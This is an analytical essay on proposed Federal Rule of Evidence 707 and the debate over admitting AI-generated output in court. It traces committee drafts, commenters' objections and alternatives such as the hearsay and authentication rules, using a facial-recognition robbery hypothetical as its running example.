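Part (e) takes its definition of AI from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Under that act, AI is a machine-based system that works toward goals people have set and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect "real or virtual environments." Capra had considered a simpler definition, software that does what people previously thought required human cognition, but found it "pretty content-free."

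The definition resolves the complaint about emails and faxes by excluding them, because they make no predictions or recommendations. It easily covers a program that predicts whether a suspect will reoffend. But it is still broad, since even a thermostat arguably makes decisions that influence a real environment. Whether the rule applies therefore depends mostly on the condition about expert testimony.

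Roth warned that a rule about AI might leave out older software, such as the programs that calculate blood-alcohol levels. Courts have always tested those programs under Rule 702 when an expert relies on them. DNA software raises the same problem. The Justice Department maintained in November 2025 that certain programs used no machine learning. Roth agreed about two of them but thought courts should regulate their complex output anyway. Under the redraft, a defendant who wanted to challenge such a program might first have to prove that it counts as AI.

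Limiting Rule 707 to AI is a real loss, because the argument for the rule never depended on AI. The argument was that nobody should be able to avoid Rule 702 by leaving out the expert, and a conventional program can replace an expert as easily as a neural network can. Capra was probably right that the word "machine-generated" added nothing, but "artificial intelligence" may exclude software for reasons unrelated to reliability. He suggested that a rule that covers too little might be better than one that covers too much.

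Generated content is another weak spot in the 2020 definition, which does not mention images, sound or text. The working draft of Rule 901(c) uses a definition from a 2023 executive order that mentions all three. Capra listed AI that "improves" a video and AI that summarizes a mass of documents among the evidence courts will soon see. A lawyer offering a sharpened video could argue that the software had made no predictions or decisions. The challenger could reply that every pixel the software added was a prediction of what the camera would have seen. That reply seems right, but a judge would first have to learn how such software works.

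The Justice Department raised two further problems. It uses a different definition of AI, and many common forensic tools combine AI with other technology. In May the members decided to ask technical experts about the definition.

### What a judge would consider

The published note listed two questions for the judge. One was whether the system's inputs were good enough, including whether its training data (the examples from which it learned) represented the population involved in the case. The other was whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case.

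The redraft keeps both and adds three more, on records, independent testing and disclosure. On records, the judge should look at what the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result. That language comes almost word for word from a comment by the lawyer Robert Thies. It could be a problem for chatbots, which the New York City Bar Association observed give varying answers to the same prompt. The association wondered whether courts would treat this as unreliable in itself or tolerate some variation.

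The factor on independent testing concerns whether anyone other than the developer has evaluated the system and whether the challenger can get access to it, for example through a research license. Roth proposed an earlier version in November 2025, and Shapiro objected that it would count against government software that the government could not share. Roth replied that it would hurt only owners who refused licenses to everyone except law enforcement, and she wanted to give those owners a reason to grant licenses more widely. The factor on disclosure, also Roth's idea, concerns whether the challenger has received enough information about how and why the process works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose. It gives a judge some leverage over trade secrets, because a vendor's silence would weaken the proponent's case for admission.

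These factors appear only in the note, so a judge could weigh them lightly. They would also be hard to update because, as Capra reminded one commenter, the committee cannot revise a note without also amending the rule's text.

### Systems that nobody can explain

Nobody, including the developers, can fully explain how some AI systems reach their results. Such a system is trained by adjusting an enormous number of internal settings until its answers match known examples, rather than by developers writing out its rules, and people cannot read those settings as reasons. The committee's note loosely describes this kind of system as a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself."

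Under the note, a judge should usually exclude the output of such a system because the proponent will not have shown that its method is reliable. The committee compares the system to a human expert who relies on experience alone and must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion. But a proponent may overcome the problem by explaining how the developers trained the system and proving, for example with validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

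Capra's memo quotes articles on both sides of whether testing can substitute for explanation. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney think good testing can. They borrow a question from the AI textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather trust an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has made a hundred safe flights but comes with no explanation. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito insist on transparency. They describe a program that learned to identify horses by a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures, and another that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

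The horse program would have done well on any test that used pictures from the same collection. A low error rate therefore means little unless the test resembles the case at hand, so the factor on similar circumstances matters a great deal for these systems. For the same reason, a judge considering the aircraft question would want to know which routes the hundred flights had taken.

The redraft also made a small change here that fits poorly with part (b). The earlier note let a proponent show how developers had trained an unexplainable system, and it did not specify who had to show this. The redraft adds "through an expert." This seems to exclude systems that nobody can explain from the exception for exceptional circumstances, although the main argument for the exception was that testing might someday make an expert's explanation unnecessary.

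### The robbery case under each version

In the earlier example, an officer ran a still from a shop camera through a facial-recognition program, which returned the defendant's picture with a score of 94. Under the published rule, the prosecutor would have to satisfy all four requirements of Rule 702 because the match is machine-generated, the officer is not an expert, a human examiner who declared a match would be one, and the program is not a simple instrument.

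The officer could partly address the last of them by testifying about which image she used and how she ran the search. She could not say whether the program's training data included enough people who look like the defendant, or how often it errs on grainy footage shot from above. The prosecutor might offer the vendor's own study, but if that study used clear, front-facing photographs, the judge should find that it does not fit the case. A better study might be enough without an expert, because the published text did not require one, though the note warned that the proponent would find it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to do without one.

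Under the redraft, the prosecutor would have to notify the defense of the plan to offer the match as evidence. The program should meet the definition, since it predicts that two images show the same person. The prosecutor would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system to the judge, and almost certainly would if nobody can explain how it compares faces. The defense could point out that it had received no information about the program or that the vendor licenses it only to police.

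If the judge admitted the match, the jury might still hear about it only from the officer. The defense could call its own expert or show that the program had returned inconsistent results. It could also ask the judge to tell jurors not to assume that a machine is reliable. The November 2025 version of that instruction also warned against assuming that a machine is unreliable, but the redraft omits that warning.

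Neither version would help a suspect whose case never reaches trial. In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man sued over his arrest and jailing in St. Louis, which he said resulted largely from a false facial-recognition match. The police had searched a database made up mostly of people of color who had received traffic tickets, and the officers had no training in the software. A federal judge let his failure-to-train claim proceed. Capra cited the case, which closely resembles the robbery case, as an example of the problem that Rule 707 addresses. But apart from privilege, the evidence rules do not apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant, so police could still arrest someone based on a match that no jury would ever hear about.

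## The case against a new rule on machine output

Opponents of Rule 707 included the Justice Department, the largest association of plaintiffs' lawyers and a group that represents corporate defendants. Some thought judges could already keep unreliable machine output from juries, and others thought the rule would let more of it in.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

The Justice Department argued against Rule 707 in a letter of February 13, 2026, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reprinted in its May agenda book. The Department contended that the new rule would add nothing. If only an expert could give the conclusion that a program produced, Rule 702 already applies. If a lay witness could present it, as with a security video or a toll-plaza log, Rule 707 would not apply.

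The first half of the argument is the weak point, because Rule 702 may not apply to a conclusion that no expert presents. The department responds that judges have other ways to exclude a conclusion that needs an expert. It disagrees with Capra mostly about whether those other ways work.

Capra rejected Rule 403, which many lawyers would think of first. Several appeals courts have held that a judge weighing evidence under that rule must assume it is true. In 2013, the Ninth Circuit held that a trial judge erred by excluding a birth certificate as untrustworthy. By that reasoning, a judge would have to assume that a doubtful facial-recognition match is correct, so a party could not use Rule 403 to object that the program is inaccurate. A party could still object that jurors will mistake a score of 94 for a 94 percent chance, because they could make that mistake even if the program works perfectly.

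The department also cited Rule 611(a), which lets judges control the manner and order in which parties present evidence. Elizabeth Shapiro had asked in November 2025 whether a judge could use the rule to require an expert. In a 2021 survey of the rule's reported uses, Capra had found 25 kinds of order, none of which excluded evidence for being unreliable.

Jeannine Kenney, a plaintiffs' antitrust lawyer, made the fullest case for relying on authentication, in testimony at the January 15 hearing (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2026). She argued that someone has to vouch for the accuracy of computer output. A person can do that for a database because they know what went into it, she said, but any such assurance about AI is an opinion, so a competent opponent would challenge it under Rule 702.

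Two recent cases had opposite outcomes. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), prosecutors offered spreadsheets of intercepted messages, with a certificate stating little more than that European police had copied the files from a storage device. The defense said someone had probably used AI to make the spreadsheets. The judge refused to admit them without a better showing of accuracy, as Kenney would have predicted. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman whose mail was going missing put an Apple AirTag in an envelope addressed to herself and tracked it to the defendant's home. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had tested it in a letter to her brother, and the Eighth Circuit held that this was enough.

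Capra called *Gafford* exactly the kind of case that can happen without a rule, and he thought the *Gogic* judge had arguably treated a reliability question as one of authenticity. But he had also assured commenters that Rule 707 would not cover routine data, and the location of a tracking tag looks fairly routine. If that data should have to meet the expert-witness standard, the commenters' worries about the rule's scope were more reasonable than he allowed.

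The department's best argument, made in its letter and not addressed in Capra's reply, is that judges routinely hear objections under Rule 701 to lay testimony that requires specialized knowledge. But that rule limits only what witnesses say, so it would not obviously exclude a printout offered with a certificate instead of a witness.

Whether the rule is redundant therefore depends largely on how trial judges handle these objections. Owens, the federal defender, told the committee that judges rule on them inconsistently and often without a written opinion. If she is right, a shortage of reported cases does not show that anyone is checking reliability. The redraft does not affect this argument, because it closes the same gap as the published rule and the department can still deny that the gap exists.

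### Whether it is too early

The department also called the problem largely hypothetical. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association, whose members often rule on expert evidence, wanted to see what problems arose before the committee created a rule that might be unnecessary or soon out of date. The American Board of Trial Advocates said that parties do not often offer AI output without an expert. (The board is a separate body from the American Bar Association, which does not appear in Capra's summary of the comments.)

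Thomas Allman, a retired lawyer, urged caution because of his years of work on Rule 37(e) of the civil procedure rules, which deals with lost electronic records. He told the January hearing that the rule's drafters "jumped the gun" in 2006 and had to redo their work in 2015. He had also searched for cases in which a party offered AI output without an expert and found almost none. A lawyer who tried it would be "a fool," he said, because cross-examination would discredit the evidence.

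Capra replied that police officers who had merely pressed the button were already introducing facial-recognition results in criminal cases. Allman answered that he was "quite in favor of that" and suggested that judges could take judicial notice of forensic tests that had proved reliable over time. Capra said that facial recognition needed explaining. The two men may have misunderstood each other, and both apologized for the confusion.

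Kenney gave a good reason why civil lawyers rarely see the problem. They want an expert on the stand, ideally one the jury likes, because a human being makes the number persuasive. That supports what she and Allman said about civil cases, but it does not apply to a prosecutor whose witness is a police officer jurors may already trust.

Capra counted 24 commenters who thought a rule was necessary now and 12 who thought it premature. The Justice Department reviewed many of the same comments, along with the hearing testimony, and found overwhelming support for further study. Both descriptions can be fair, because many people who wanted a rule did not want the proposed one. Neither is good evidence of how often the problem occurs, since the commenters were self-selected.

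Alex Dahl, the general counsel of Lawyers for Civil Justice, thought the committee was right to get ahead of the problem. But he did not think it so urgent that "any rule is better than no rule," and he expected the committee to learn from case law in the meantime. When Capra asked whether he disagreed with Allman, Dahl conceded that now was the time to write a rule. Case law may not teach the committee much, however, because of the unwritten rulings Owens described. Judges may decide these disputes for years without leaving much for a committee to study.

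The American Association for Justice's *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026) offers a different argument for patience, that a narrow rule is easier to strengthen later than an overly broad one is to repeal. The association, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, cites the period when Rule 11 of the civil rules required judges to punish lawyers for baseless filings. By its account, the requirement produced many side disputes without deterring abuse. The committee's redraft moves in the direction the association wanted by covering only AI. But a narrow rule also has drawbacks for people whose cases come up before the committee strengthens it.

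Capra's main reply on timing was that a rule takes years to reach the courts. He doubted that it would still be too early in December 2028, then the soonest a revised rule could take effect. That date has since slipped by a year, which strengthens his point but also gives the opponents much of what they asked for.

### Whether the rule invites parties to drop the expert

The Washington Legal Foundation's *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) gives the clearest example of this fear. Someone with no training in economics enters market data into a sophisticated program and asks whether a merger will hurt consumers, and the program predicts that it will. A plaintiff's lawyer then offers the output directly as evidence or calls the person who ran the program to testify, which is far cheaper than hiring an economist. The jury gets what looks like expert analysis, but nobody has checked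 the calculations.

Capra replied that parties can already do this. Kenney read the present rules as forbidding it, so she saw a rule that set conditions for it as a "pathway." *Gafford* gives some support to Capra's reading of current law, and *Gogic* gives some to Kenney's.

The foundation also objected that a judge who was 60 percent confident in an AI system's output could admit it, which it thought would encourage parties to rely on such systems. But a judge can admit a human expert's testimony at the same 60 percent, and authentication alone requires less, so the objection is that the preponderance standard is too low for machines. The foundation wanted a standard of clear and convincing evidence instead.

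Lawyers for Civil Justice asked that machine opinions be admitted, by default, only through an expert. The redraft largely meets this request by ordinarily requiring the proponent to provide an expert to the judge. It also removes the exemption for "simple scientific instruments," which the foundation feared would let lay witnesses present the output of econometric tools.

But the objection that the rule would invite AI evidence without an expert still applies to the heading, and the redraft may have made the problem worse. The version that members preferred is headed "Evidence Produced By Artificial Intelligence and Presented at Trial Without an Expert." The headings of the other two redrafts stop after "Intelligence." Robert Levy, a lawyer for Exxon Mobil, had warned at the January hearing that people would misread the rule, and he agreed when Capra asked whether the heading should be more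 specific. The longer heading is accurate, but a lawyer skimming the rules could easily think it describes something they allow.

### What a jury can do without a witness to question

For Dahl, the fundamental problem was that "machines can't be cross-examined." An expert who testifies has to defend the work first to the judge and then in front of the jury. Rule 707 could eliminate the defense before the jury. John Siffert, a committee member in private practice, and two colleagues described the same gap in a Law360 article that Capra reprinted for the other members.

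Capra accepted that the loss was real. The committee's note offers only partial substitutes, mainly the challenger's own evidence and a warning from the judge to the jury. Siffert and his colleagues observed that the note does not specify what the warning should contain. A judge might tell jurors to look for corroboration, for example, or simply to be careful.

These substitutes put most of the work on the challenger. A defendant who can't afford an expert will have trouble explaining to a jury why a program tends to fail on grainy footage. Joseph Zaki, who builds systems for verifying evidence and supported the rule, told the hearing that the challenger needs at least a complete record of what the program processed. Without one, nobody can tell whether inputs were missing or altered. The redraft's factor on records helps with this.

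A party cannot resolve doubts about an AI's reliability simply by questioning it, because its answers are unsworn and are more output of the kind in dispute. The judge in *Matter of Weber* came close to this by asking Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. The reply was sensible advice that experts should always check them.

Capra drafted a version that would have solved the problem directly by requiring an expert whom the other side could cross-examine at trial. He pointed out that this would turn Rule 707 into Rule 702. He also doubted that a rule could specify what the expert had to say, since an expert might testify only to having pushed the button. The members chose the middle version instead, so the objection stands. But it supports a stricter rule more than it supports having no rule, because when a jury receives a printout today, the other side has nobody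 to cross-examine either.

### Why plaintiffs' and defense lawyers objected

The plaintiffs' bar mostly feared losing evidence it now uses without difficulty. The American Association for Justice gave the example of an injured truck driver who relies on the electronic log that federal regulators require. Under a broad reading of the published rule, the driver might have to prove that the log works. The association also thought the committee had heard too much from academics and too little from trial lawyers. It doubted that experts always understand AI better than lay witnesses, and cited a survey in which 71 percent of psychologists had never used AI in their practice.

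Lawyers on the defense side were more worried about what the rule would let in, such as the merger analysis in the foundation's example. Opinions did not always divide along these lines. Levy, speaking from a large company's point of view, feared challenges to ordinary business records, while Kenney shared the defense bar's concern about what the rule would admit. The association and Lawyers for Civil Justice also agreed that the rule should not borrow its test from Rule 702, a point the association called a "rare agreement."

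Kenney raised a problem that no other lawyer on either side pressed. Many companies use algorithms to predict demand and set prices, and those predictions may be central evidence in a price-fixing case. She thought a plaintiff should not have to prove that a defendant's own software was accurate. Capra interrupted to say that the rule did not cover such evidence. Kenney answered that, under the rule's text, coverage depended on whether output resembled an expert's opinion, not on who had produced it or why.

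Capra is probably right when the plaintiff offers the predictions only to show what the company knew or did, because their accuracy does not matter for that purpose. Kenney has the stronger argument when the plaintiff wants the jury to believe the predictions, for instance to prove how much customers would have bought at a lower price, because a person who made that forecast in court would need to be an expert. The redraft has no exception for an opponent's own output, so this objection still applies.

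The association proposed its own exemption for instruments "routinely used to produce the output." This would cover truck logs, but it would also seem to cover facial-recognition searches by a police department that runs them every day. The redraft instead protects the truck driver by defining AI to exclude most simple recording devices.

For evidence that does count as AI, the redraft raises the plaintiffs' costs because it ordinarily requires them to hire an expert. The American Board of Trial Advocates had already complained about the cost of the published version. Capra answered that the rule exists to stop parties from saving money by going without an expert. That is a fair answer to the lawyer with the merger analysis, but it is harder on a plaintiff with a small claim whose evidence comes from a system that its owner will not explain.

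### The Justice Department's practical objections

The redraft does not fully resolve several of the department's narrower complaints, including one about timing. Parties in civil cases usually name their experts early and challenge each other's evidence much later, so a party that planned to offer AI output without an expert might face a serious challenge after the deadline for naming one. The redraft includes a warning to the proponent that an expert is ordinarily necessary, and it requires notice to the challenger. But it sets no deadline for the challenger to object, so the proponent depends on the judge's scheduling order for protection.

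Another complaint concerns records that people and software produce together. An AI tool might draft meeting minutes for an employee to correct, or help a radiologist read a scan before signing off on it. The department feared that lawyers would have to work out which parts of such records the software produced. Changing "machine-generated" to "a product of artificial intelligence" does not settle how much human review makes a record a person's work. The problem will grow as more offices adopt these tools.

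The department also worried that, as a repeat litigant, it could win a challenge to a crime-lab tool and still face the same challenge from the next defendant, while every later defendant would cite a single loss. Capra does not respond to this in his memo. But the same thing can already happen when an expert relies on the tool, and later defendants ought to know about a ruling that it is unreliable.

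The redraft moves further from the department's position on forensic testing. The department's letter argues that each laboratory has to validate its methods with its own staff and equipment, and that a general test by outsiders is "meaningless." The redraft tells judges to ask whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system. The department is right that an outside study cannot show that a particular laboratory uses a program properly, but that does not make the study useless, because a laboratory that checks only its own use of a program may never find a flaw in the program itself.

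## The case for stricter or separate tests for machines

Many people who accepted that Rule 702 leaves a gap thought its four requirements were not enough to fill it. Some wanted questions written for software instead of human witnesses. Others wanted to require an expert in every case, or to give the opposing party more access to the program. A few looked beyond Rule 702 to the rules on authentication and hearsay.

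### Questions written for software

Rule 702 concerns an expert's "specialized knowledge" and "testimony," and software has neither. William Carlucci, a lawyer at Barnes & Thornburg, noted in an outline that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published for its January 29 hearing that a chatbot's knowledge is general. He also noted that when a lay witness presents the chatbot's answer, "testimony" could mean either the answer or the witness's account of it.

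Roth saw this as a drafting problem. Her version would apply the four requirements to a "computer-generated conclusion" and leave out the words "knowledge" and "testimony." She advised against the word "opinion," because a proponent could argue that only people have opinions. The May 2026 redraft also leaves out "knowledge" and "testimony."

A more serious objection is that Rule 702 points judges toward the wrong facts. The Center for Democracy and Technology and five other groups argued that an AI system is more reliable if its developers trained it on good, unbiased data, and that nothing in Rule 702 covers training data. The Innocence Project wanted a separate rule under which a judge would consider:

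- whether the developers built and tested the system on data that represent the people in the case
- whether the training and testing methods were sound, with independent testing and peer review
- whether the system had proved accurate at the kind of task it performed
- whether anything went wrong in the particular run
- whether the test results support the specific inference that the proponent wants the jury to draw

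In his April 2026 memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Capra answered that Rule 702 already covers each of these. For example, a judge can treat unrepresentative training data as insufficient data. A system used for a task it was not built for does not fit the case, and a Washington court had excluded AI evidence for that reason in *Washington v. Puloka*. Capra also recalled that in 2022 the committee had rejected a rule holding forensic experts to slightly more detailed standards than other experts.

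He is right that a judge can consider all five questions now. The list would matter most to judges who would not think of them on their own. It would also carry more weight in a rule's text than in a note, where the committee put its own factors.

In the robbery case, the prosecutor would have the most trouble with the last question. The vendor may know how often its program finds the right person when that person's photograph is in the database, but may not know how often a match with a score of 94 from a blurry image is wrong. The prosecutor would have to find a study that measured this, pay for one, or give up the match.

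Allman thought any rule premature, but he told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that if there were one, he would want it to focus on systems that even their developers do not understand and presume their output inadmissible unless the proponent showed good cause. Under the committee's note, judges should already exclude such output in most cases when no expert testifies. Allman's presumption would also apply to an expert who relied on the system.

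Jonathan Redgrave, a lawyer who testified in January, and two co-authors proposed the strictest rule. It would ban AI output as a substitute for expert testimony but would let a human expert rely on the output after showing that the system was reliable for the task. The prosecutor would therefore need an expert, such as a trained face examiner, whose opinion independently met Rule 702.

Roth found three defects in this proposal, and Capra and Furman agreed. It defined AI as something that cannot be cross-examined, which might leave out any system that can answer questions. Its ban was so broad that it might exclude readings from a digital thermometer. Its exception for "ordinary fact evidence" could also admit most of the banned material.

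### What a facial-recognition search returns

Much of the support for a stricter rule came from experience in criminal cases. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) gave the committee a detailed account of how police use facial recognition. The software compares the suspect's face with every face in a database and returns a ranked list of candidates, sometimes hundreds, rather than identifying one person. The true suspect may be far down the list or missing from it.

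This makes the officer's testimony in the robbery case more misleading than it first appears. The defendant's picture may have been one of fifty, and another man may have scored 93. The image may also have been a kind the program handles badly. Accuracy falls with poor lighting, low resolution and faces turned away from the camera, and false matches are more common for women, young adults and people of color.

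An officer may know none of this. In an ACLU lawsuit over a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the analyst who testified for the police department about its searches did not know which algorithms the software used. When a lawyer asked about the number under each photograph, he answered, "I'm going to assume it's this confidence thing."

The ACLU also warned against relying on vendors' accuracy figures. ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that alerts police to gunfire, advertises 97 percent accuracy. The company gets that figure by counting every alert as correct unless a police customer reports an error. Chicago's inspector general found that 90.9 percent of alerts there led police to no gun-related incident. Some of those alerts may have been correct, since someone can fire a gun and leave no trace, but the finding shows that the company's figure is not the kind of error rate a validation study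 would produce.

Owens, the Idaho federal defender, was more worried about secrecy. If a vendor discloses too little, the judge, like the defense, may be unable to tell whether a system works, and can treat the missing information as a reason to skip the inquiry. She still supported Rule 707 as published and pointed out that it would not force vendors to disclose source code.

### Requiring an expert in every case

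The ACLU wanted Rule 707 to admit a conclusion that depends on specialized knowledge only if expert testimony supported it. The New York County Lawyers' Association and the Innocence Project also wanted a firm requirement of expert testimony. The New York City Bar Association agreed, though it recognized that no other federal rule effectively requires an expert to show that a specific type of evidence is reliable.

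One argument for an expert is that an expert can answer an opponent's questions. Lawyers for Civil Justice listed some of these, such as why the analysis favored this conclusion over the alternatives and whether the same inputs would give the same result. An opponent cannot ask a document follow-up questions, and the ACLU noted that the company selling the software will often have written the document.

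Another argument for stricter tests is that generally accurate software can still err in a particular case because someone failed to update or calibrate it. Kaitlyn Stone, a lawyer who testified in January, made a similar point about the fourth requirement of Rule 702, reliable application to the facts. She argued that proving a process usually works does not explain how it reached a given result.

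Capra mainly countered that validation studies might one day be enough without an expert. James Beck, a lawyer, replied that the new edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for federal judges, left no plausible way to admit AI evidence without an expert unless the parties agreed. Capra pointed to a passage in the manual allowing that courts might verify AI outputs "through technical means." He conceded that one could fairly read the manual to mean that validation without an expert was very unlikely for now.

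Feigenson and Carney argue that good testing can replace explanation, but they found no published tests of generative AI models that would satisfy a federal judge. They also found little independent evaluation of the AI programs that the justice system uses, and the few tests that outsiders had run gave mixed results. When they wrote in 2025, the case for relying on studies therefore depended mostly on studies that had not yet been done.

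In the robbery case, a good study might show that the program rarely errs on images of a certain quality, but someone would still have to tell the judge whether the shop camera's image is of that quality, and the officer cannot. This is a strong reason to require an expert at the hearing before the judge. It is a weaker reason to require an expert at trial, where the argument for one depends more on the jury's need to hear the program's limits explained.

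An expert requirement alone does not guarantee much, however. Roth supported one but warned that experts who use software are often close to "mere scriveners." In *United States v. Daniels* (2023), the government tried to introduce phone data through a lay witness. An FBI examiner swore that learning to extract the data took about five minutes and that "the software does all the work." The judge rejected the lay testimony, but the examiner's description would also fit the work of many experts. Roth wanted judges to examine the program itself rather than accept an expert's assurance that it works.

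Requiring an expert to defend the software can change whether a court admits its output. In *State v. Archambault* (2024), Minnesota prosecutors offered facial-recognition results through an expert, and the judge excluded the results as unreliable.

The prosecutor in the robbery case would have to pay someone who understands the program to prepare for a hearing and perhaps a trial. The defense would usually need its own expert to respond. Stephen Herman, a Louisiana lawyer who opposed Rule 707, objected to paying for experts whose testimony would never reach the jury. The redraft has this drawback because the expert it requires ordinarily has to persuade only the judge. Herman also worried about landlord-tenant and custody cases, since many states copy the federal rules and people in those cases often have no lawyer.

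Roth thought the burden on poorer litigants would be small. They could still offer a map from Google Earth or a list of common symptoms from WebMD if a judge could take judicial notice of it. Judicial notice would not help a tenant whose case depends on a conclusion that requires expertise, but if a person had drawn that conclusion, she would have to pay for an expert under Rule 702 anyway.

### Access for the defense and for independent testers

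Outsiders can test a program without seeing its source code if they have a copy to run on cases with known answers. A developer can provide that copy through a research license. Roth told the committee that some developers refuse to license independent researchers, even for a fee, and that others set impossible terms, such as a veto over publishing the results. Her proposed factor on independent testing is aimed at these developers.

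Her disclosure factor compares the program with the expert it replaces. In a criminal case, that expert is subject to Criminal Rule 16 and the Jencks Act, which covers a witness's earlier statements. The redraft's note includes both factors, but neither requires disclosure. A judge could admit the match knowing that the vendor had refused every request. Roth defended this approach by comparing it to peer review, whose absence counts against a human expert's method without automatically excluding it.

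Robert Friedman of King & Spalding thought that Rule 707 left too much uncertain in civil cases. Civil Rule 26(a)(2) requires detailed disclosures for expert witnesses, so a party with no expert might list a printout as an exhibit and attach a certificate. Friedman wanted the civil rules to change alongside the evidence rules, and the New York City Bar Association wanted changes to the criminal rules as well. Capra replied that existing rules already require parties to disclose reports and tests. He added that neither the civil nor the criminal rules committee appeared to be working on AI, and that rulemaking is already slow with one committee.

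Courts have ordered some disclosure without a new rule. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey court held that the identity and design of a facial-recognition program, and the database it searched, were relevant to the program's reliability. The same year, an Illinois appeals court allowed a defendant to seek information from ShotSpotter. Roth argued that Rule 707 would add little expense because parties already fight over disclosure when an expert relies on software.

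Thies, the lawyer whose language on record-keeping appears in the redraft, listed what a proponent should be able to provide. In the robbery case, the prosecutor would hand over:

- the program's name, developer and version
- the still that the officer submitted and any changes to it
- the settings, including any minimum score
- who ran the search and when
- the other candidates and their scores
- known error rates and limits on the program's use

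Most of this should be easy to provide, because the police department ought to have it. But departments do not always keep track of it. In the Detroit case, the ACLU never learned which version of the software police had used, even after questioning five witnesses the department had designated to answer such questions.

Access for testing would be harder to provide because it depends on the vendor. A prosecutor might be unable to use a match from an accurate program because the company would not license it. Police departments could avoid this by insisting on access when they buy the software. Defendants would also need money for the license and for someone to run the tests, and the note does not provide it.

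Even so, Roth acknowledged that parties rarely offer a computer's conclusion without an expert, and she suggested that the committee could reasonably wait 12 to 24 months on Rule 707 while courts gained experience.

### Rewriting or repealing Rule 901(b)(9)

Rule 901(b)(9), on authentication, refers to a process or system that "produces an accurate result." Alongside their 2024 deepfake proposal, Grimm and Grossman suggested replacing "accurate" with "valid and reliable." Their revision would also have required a proponent who acknowledged that an item came from AI to offer evidence describing the software and showing that it gave valid and reliable results in that instance.

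Gordon Cormack and his co-authors explain, in an article Capra quotes, that a valid system gives accurate results and a reliable one does so consistently in similar circumstances. A program that is right once may have been lucky. A facial-recognition program, for example, could identify the correct man from a blurry still and then a different man from the next frame.

The new wording would not have changed the standard of proof, though. In the robbery case, the prosecutor would have to describe the program and offer some evidence that it works on images like this one. Under the sufficiency standard, a vendor's own study might be enough, even if it left the judge unconvinced. Meeting that standard would take the prosecutor little effort, but it would protect the defendant much less than Rule 702 does. Grimm and Grossman now strongly support Rule 707, which would require more.

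Allman suggested another change to the same rule, requiring the proponent to show specifically how the AI reached its conclusion. Capra again objected that the sufficiency standard is too low.

Imwinkelried would repeal Rule 901(b)(9) and have judges use Rule 702 to decide whether a system works. He thinks the sufficiency standard is the wrong one for that decision, as *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* explains.

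At its November 2025 meeting, the committee agreed that Rule 901(b)(9) was an "odd fit" among the authentication rules. It declined to recommend repeal without first studying the evidence that Rule 707 would not cover. Instead, it approved a note explaining that output satisfying Rule 707 automatically satisfies Rule 901(b)(9), but not the other way around.

The May 2026 redraft, which covers only AI, has since made repealing Rule 901(b)(9) riskier. The published Rule 707 might have made that provision largely unnecessary. Under the redraft, however, Rule 901(b)(9) may be the only rule under which a judge would examine the accuracy of data from ordinary software when a lay witness presents it. The essay on repeal recommends keeping the provision for now, although it suggests that other authentication methods could mostly replace it.

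Repeal without a replacement would help the prosecutor in the robbery case, because the officer could still authenticate the printout as a witness with knowledge and the defense could no longer point to the phrase "accurate result." Imwinkelried's proposal protects the defendant only if Rule 702, or something like Rule 707, applies to the match. The prosecutor would then have the same burden and costs as under that rule.

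### Treating AI statements as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would fill the gap with the hearsay rule. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reprints the abstract of his forthcoming *Harvard Law Review* article. He thinks that the existing rules work when an expert relies on AI, and that the trouble begins when other witnesses report what AI "told" them. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, which would keep them out unless an exception applied. (A lawyer named Cristina Cambo had raised the same possibility with the committee in January.)

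Suppose the officer in the robbery case describes the evidence to ChatGPT and then testifies that it concluded the defendant was the robber. Bellin uses nearly the same example in his abstract and observes that no current rule "squarely prevents" the testimony. The defense could object under Rule 701 that the officer is passing on an opinion not based on what he saw, but a judge might answer that the officer is only reporting words he read on a screen.

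Rule 707 might not solve this problem. It applies only if a person would need expertise to reach the same conclusion, and it takes no expertise to guess from a list of clues who committed a robbery. The prosecutor could therefore argue that the chatbot's answer falls outside the rule. The biggest advantage of Bellin's proposal is that a judge would not have to decide whether the answer resembles expert testimony. The answer would be hearsay because the chatbot gave it outside the trial and the prosecutor is offering it as true.

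The prosecutor would then look for a hearsay exception. Rule 807, the most flexible, admits hearsay with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness if it is more probative than other evidence the proponent could reasonably obtain. A chatbot's guess should not qualify, because the jury can hear the underlying clues from witnesses and the guess adds nothing trustworthy to them.

The facial-recognition match would have a better chance of being admitted. The prosecutor could offer validation studies as the guarantee of trustworthiness, but would also have to give notice and show that no better evidence was reasonably available. If a human examiner could compare the two faces, the court would probably exclude the match. The prosecutor would have to do much of what Rule 707 requires and also search for alternatives.

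Other parts of hearsay law would apply more easily to machines than one might expect. Courts could admit ordinary accounting reports as business records unless the opponent showed they were untrustworthy, which would relieve some of the Justice Department's worries. If courts treated the output of a company's pricing software as the company's own statements, the software's forecasts would not be hearsay when a plaintiff offered them against the company. As Kenney wanted, the plaintiff could then use them without first proving they were accurate.

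But some hearsay exceptions make no sense for software. The excited utterance exception, for instance, assumes that a startled person has no time to invent a lie. Furman's objection also remains, since nobody can put ChatGPT on the stand. In practice, the rule would push the proponent to find an expert who could defend the output under Rule 702, which is what Capra hopes Rule 707 would do.

A well-known weakness of the hearsay rule is that it does not cover statements offered for a purpose other than proving their truth. An officer might testify that he began investigating the defendant because of what ChatGPT told him, and jurors could easily treat ChatGPT's answer as proof of guilt. Judges already face this problem with anonymous tips, and they can exclude the testimony under Rule 403 or instruct jurors not to treat the tip as evidence that its contents are true.

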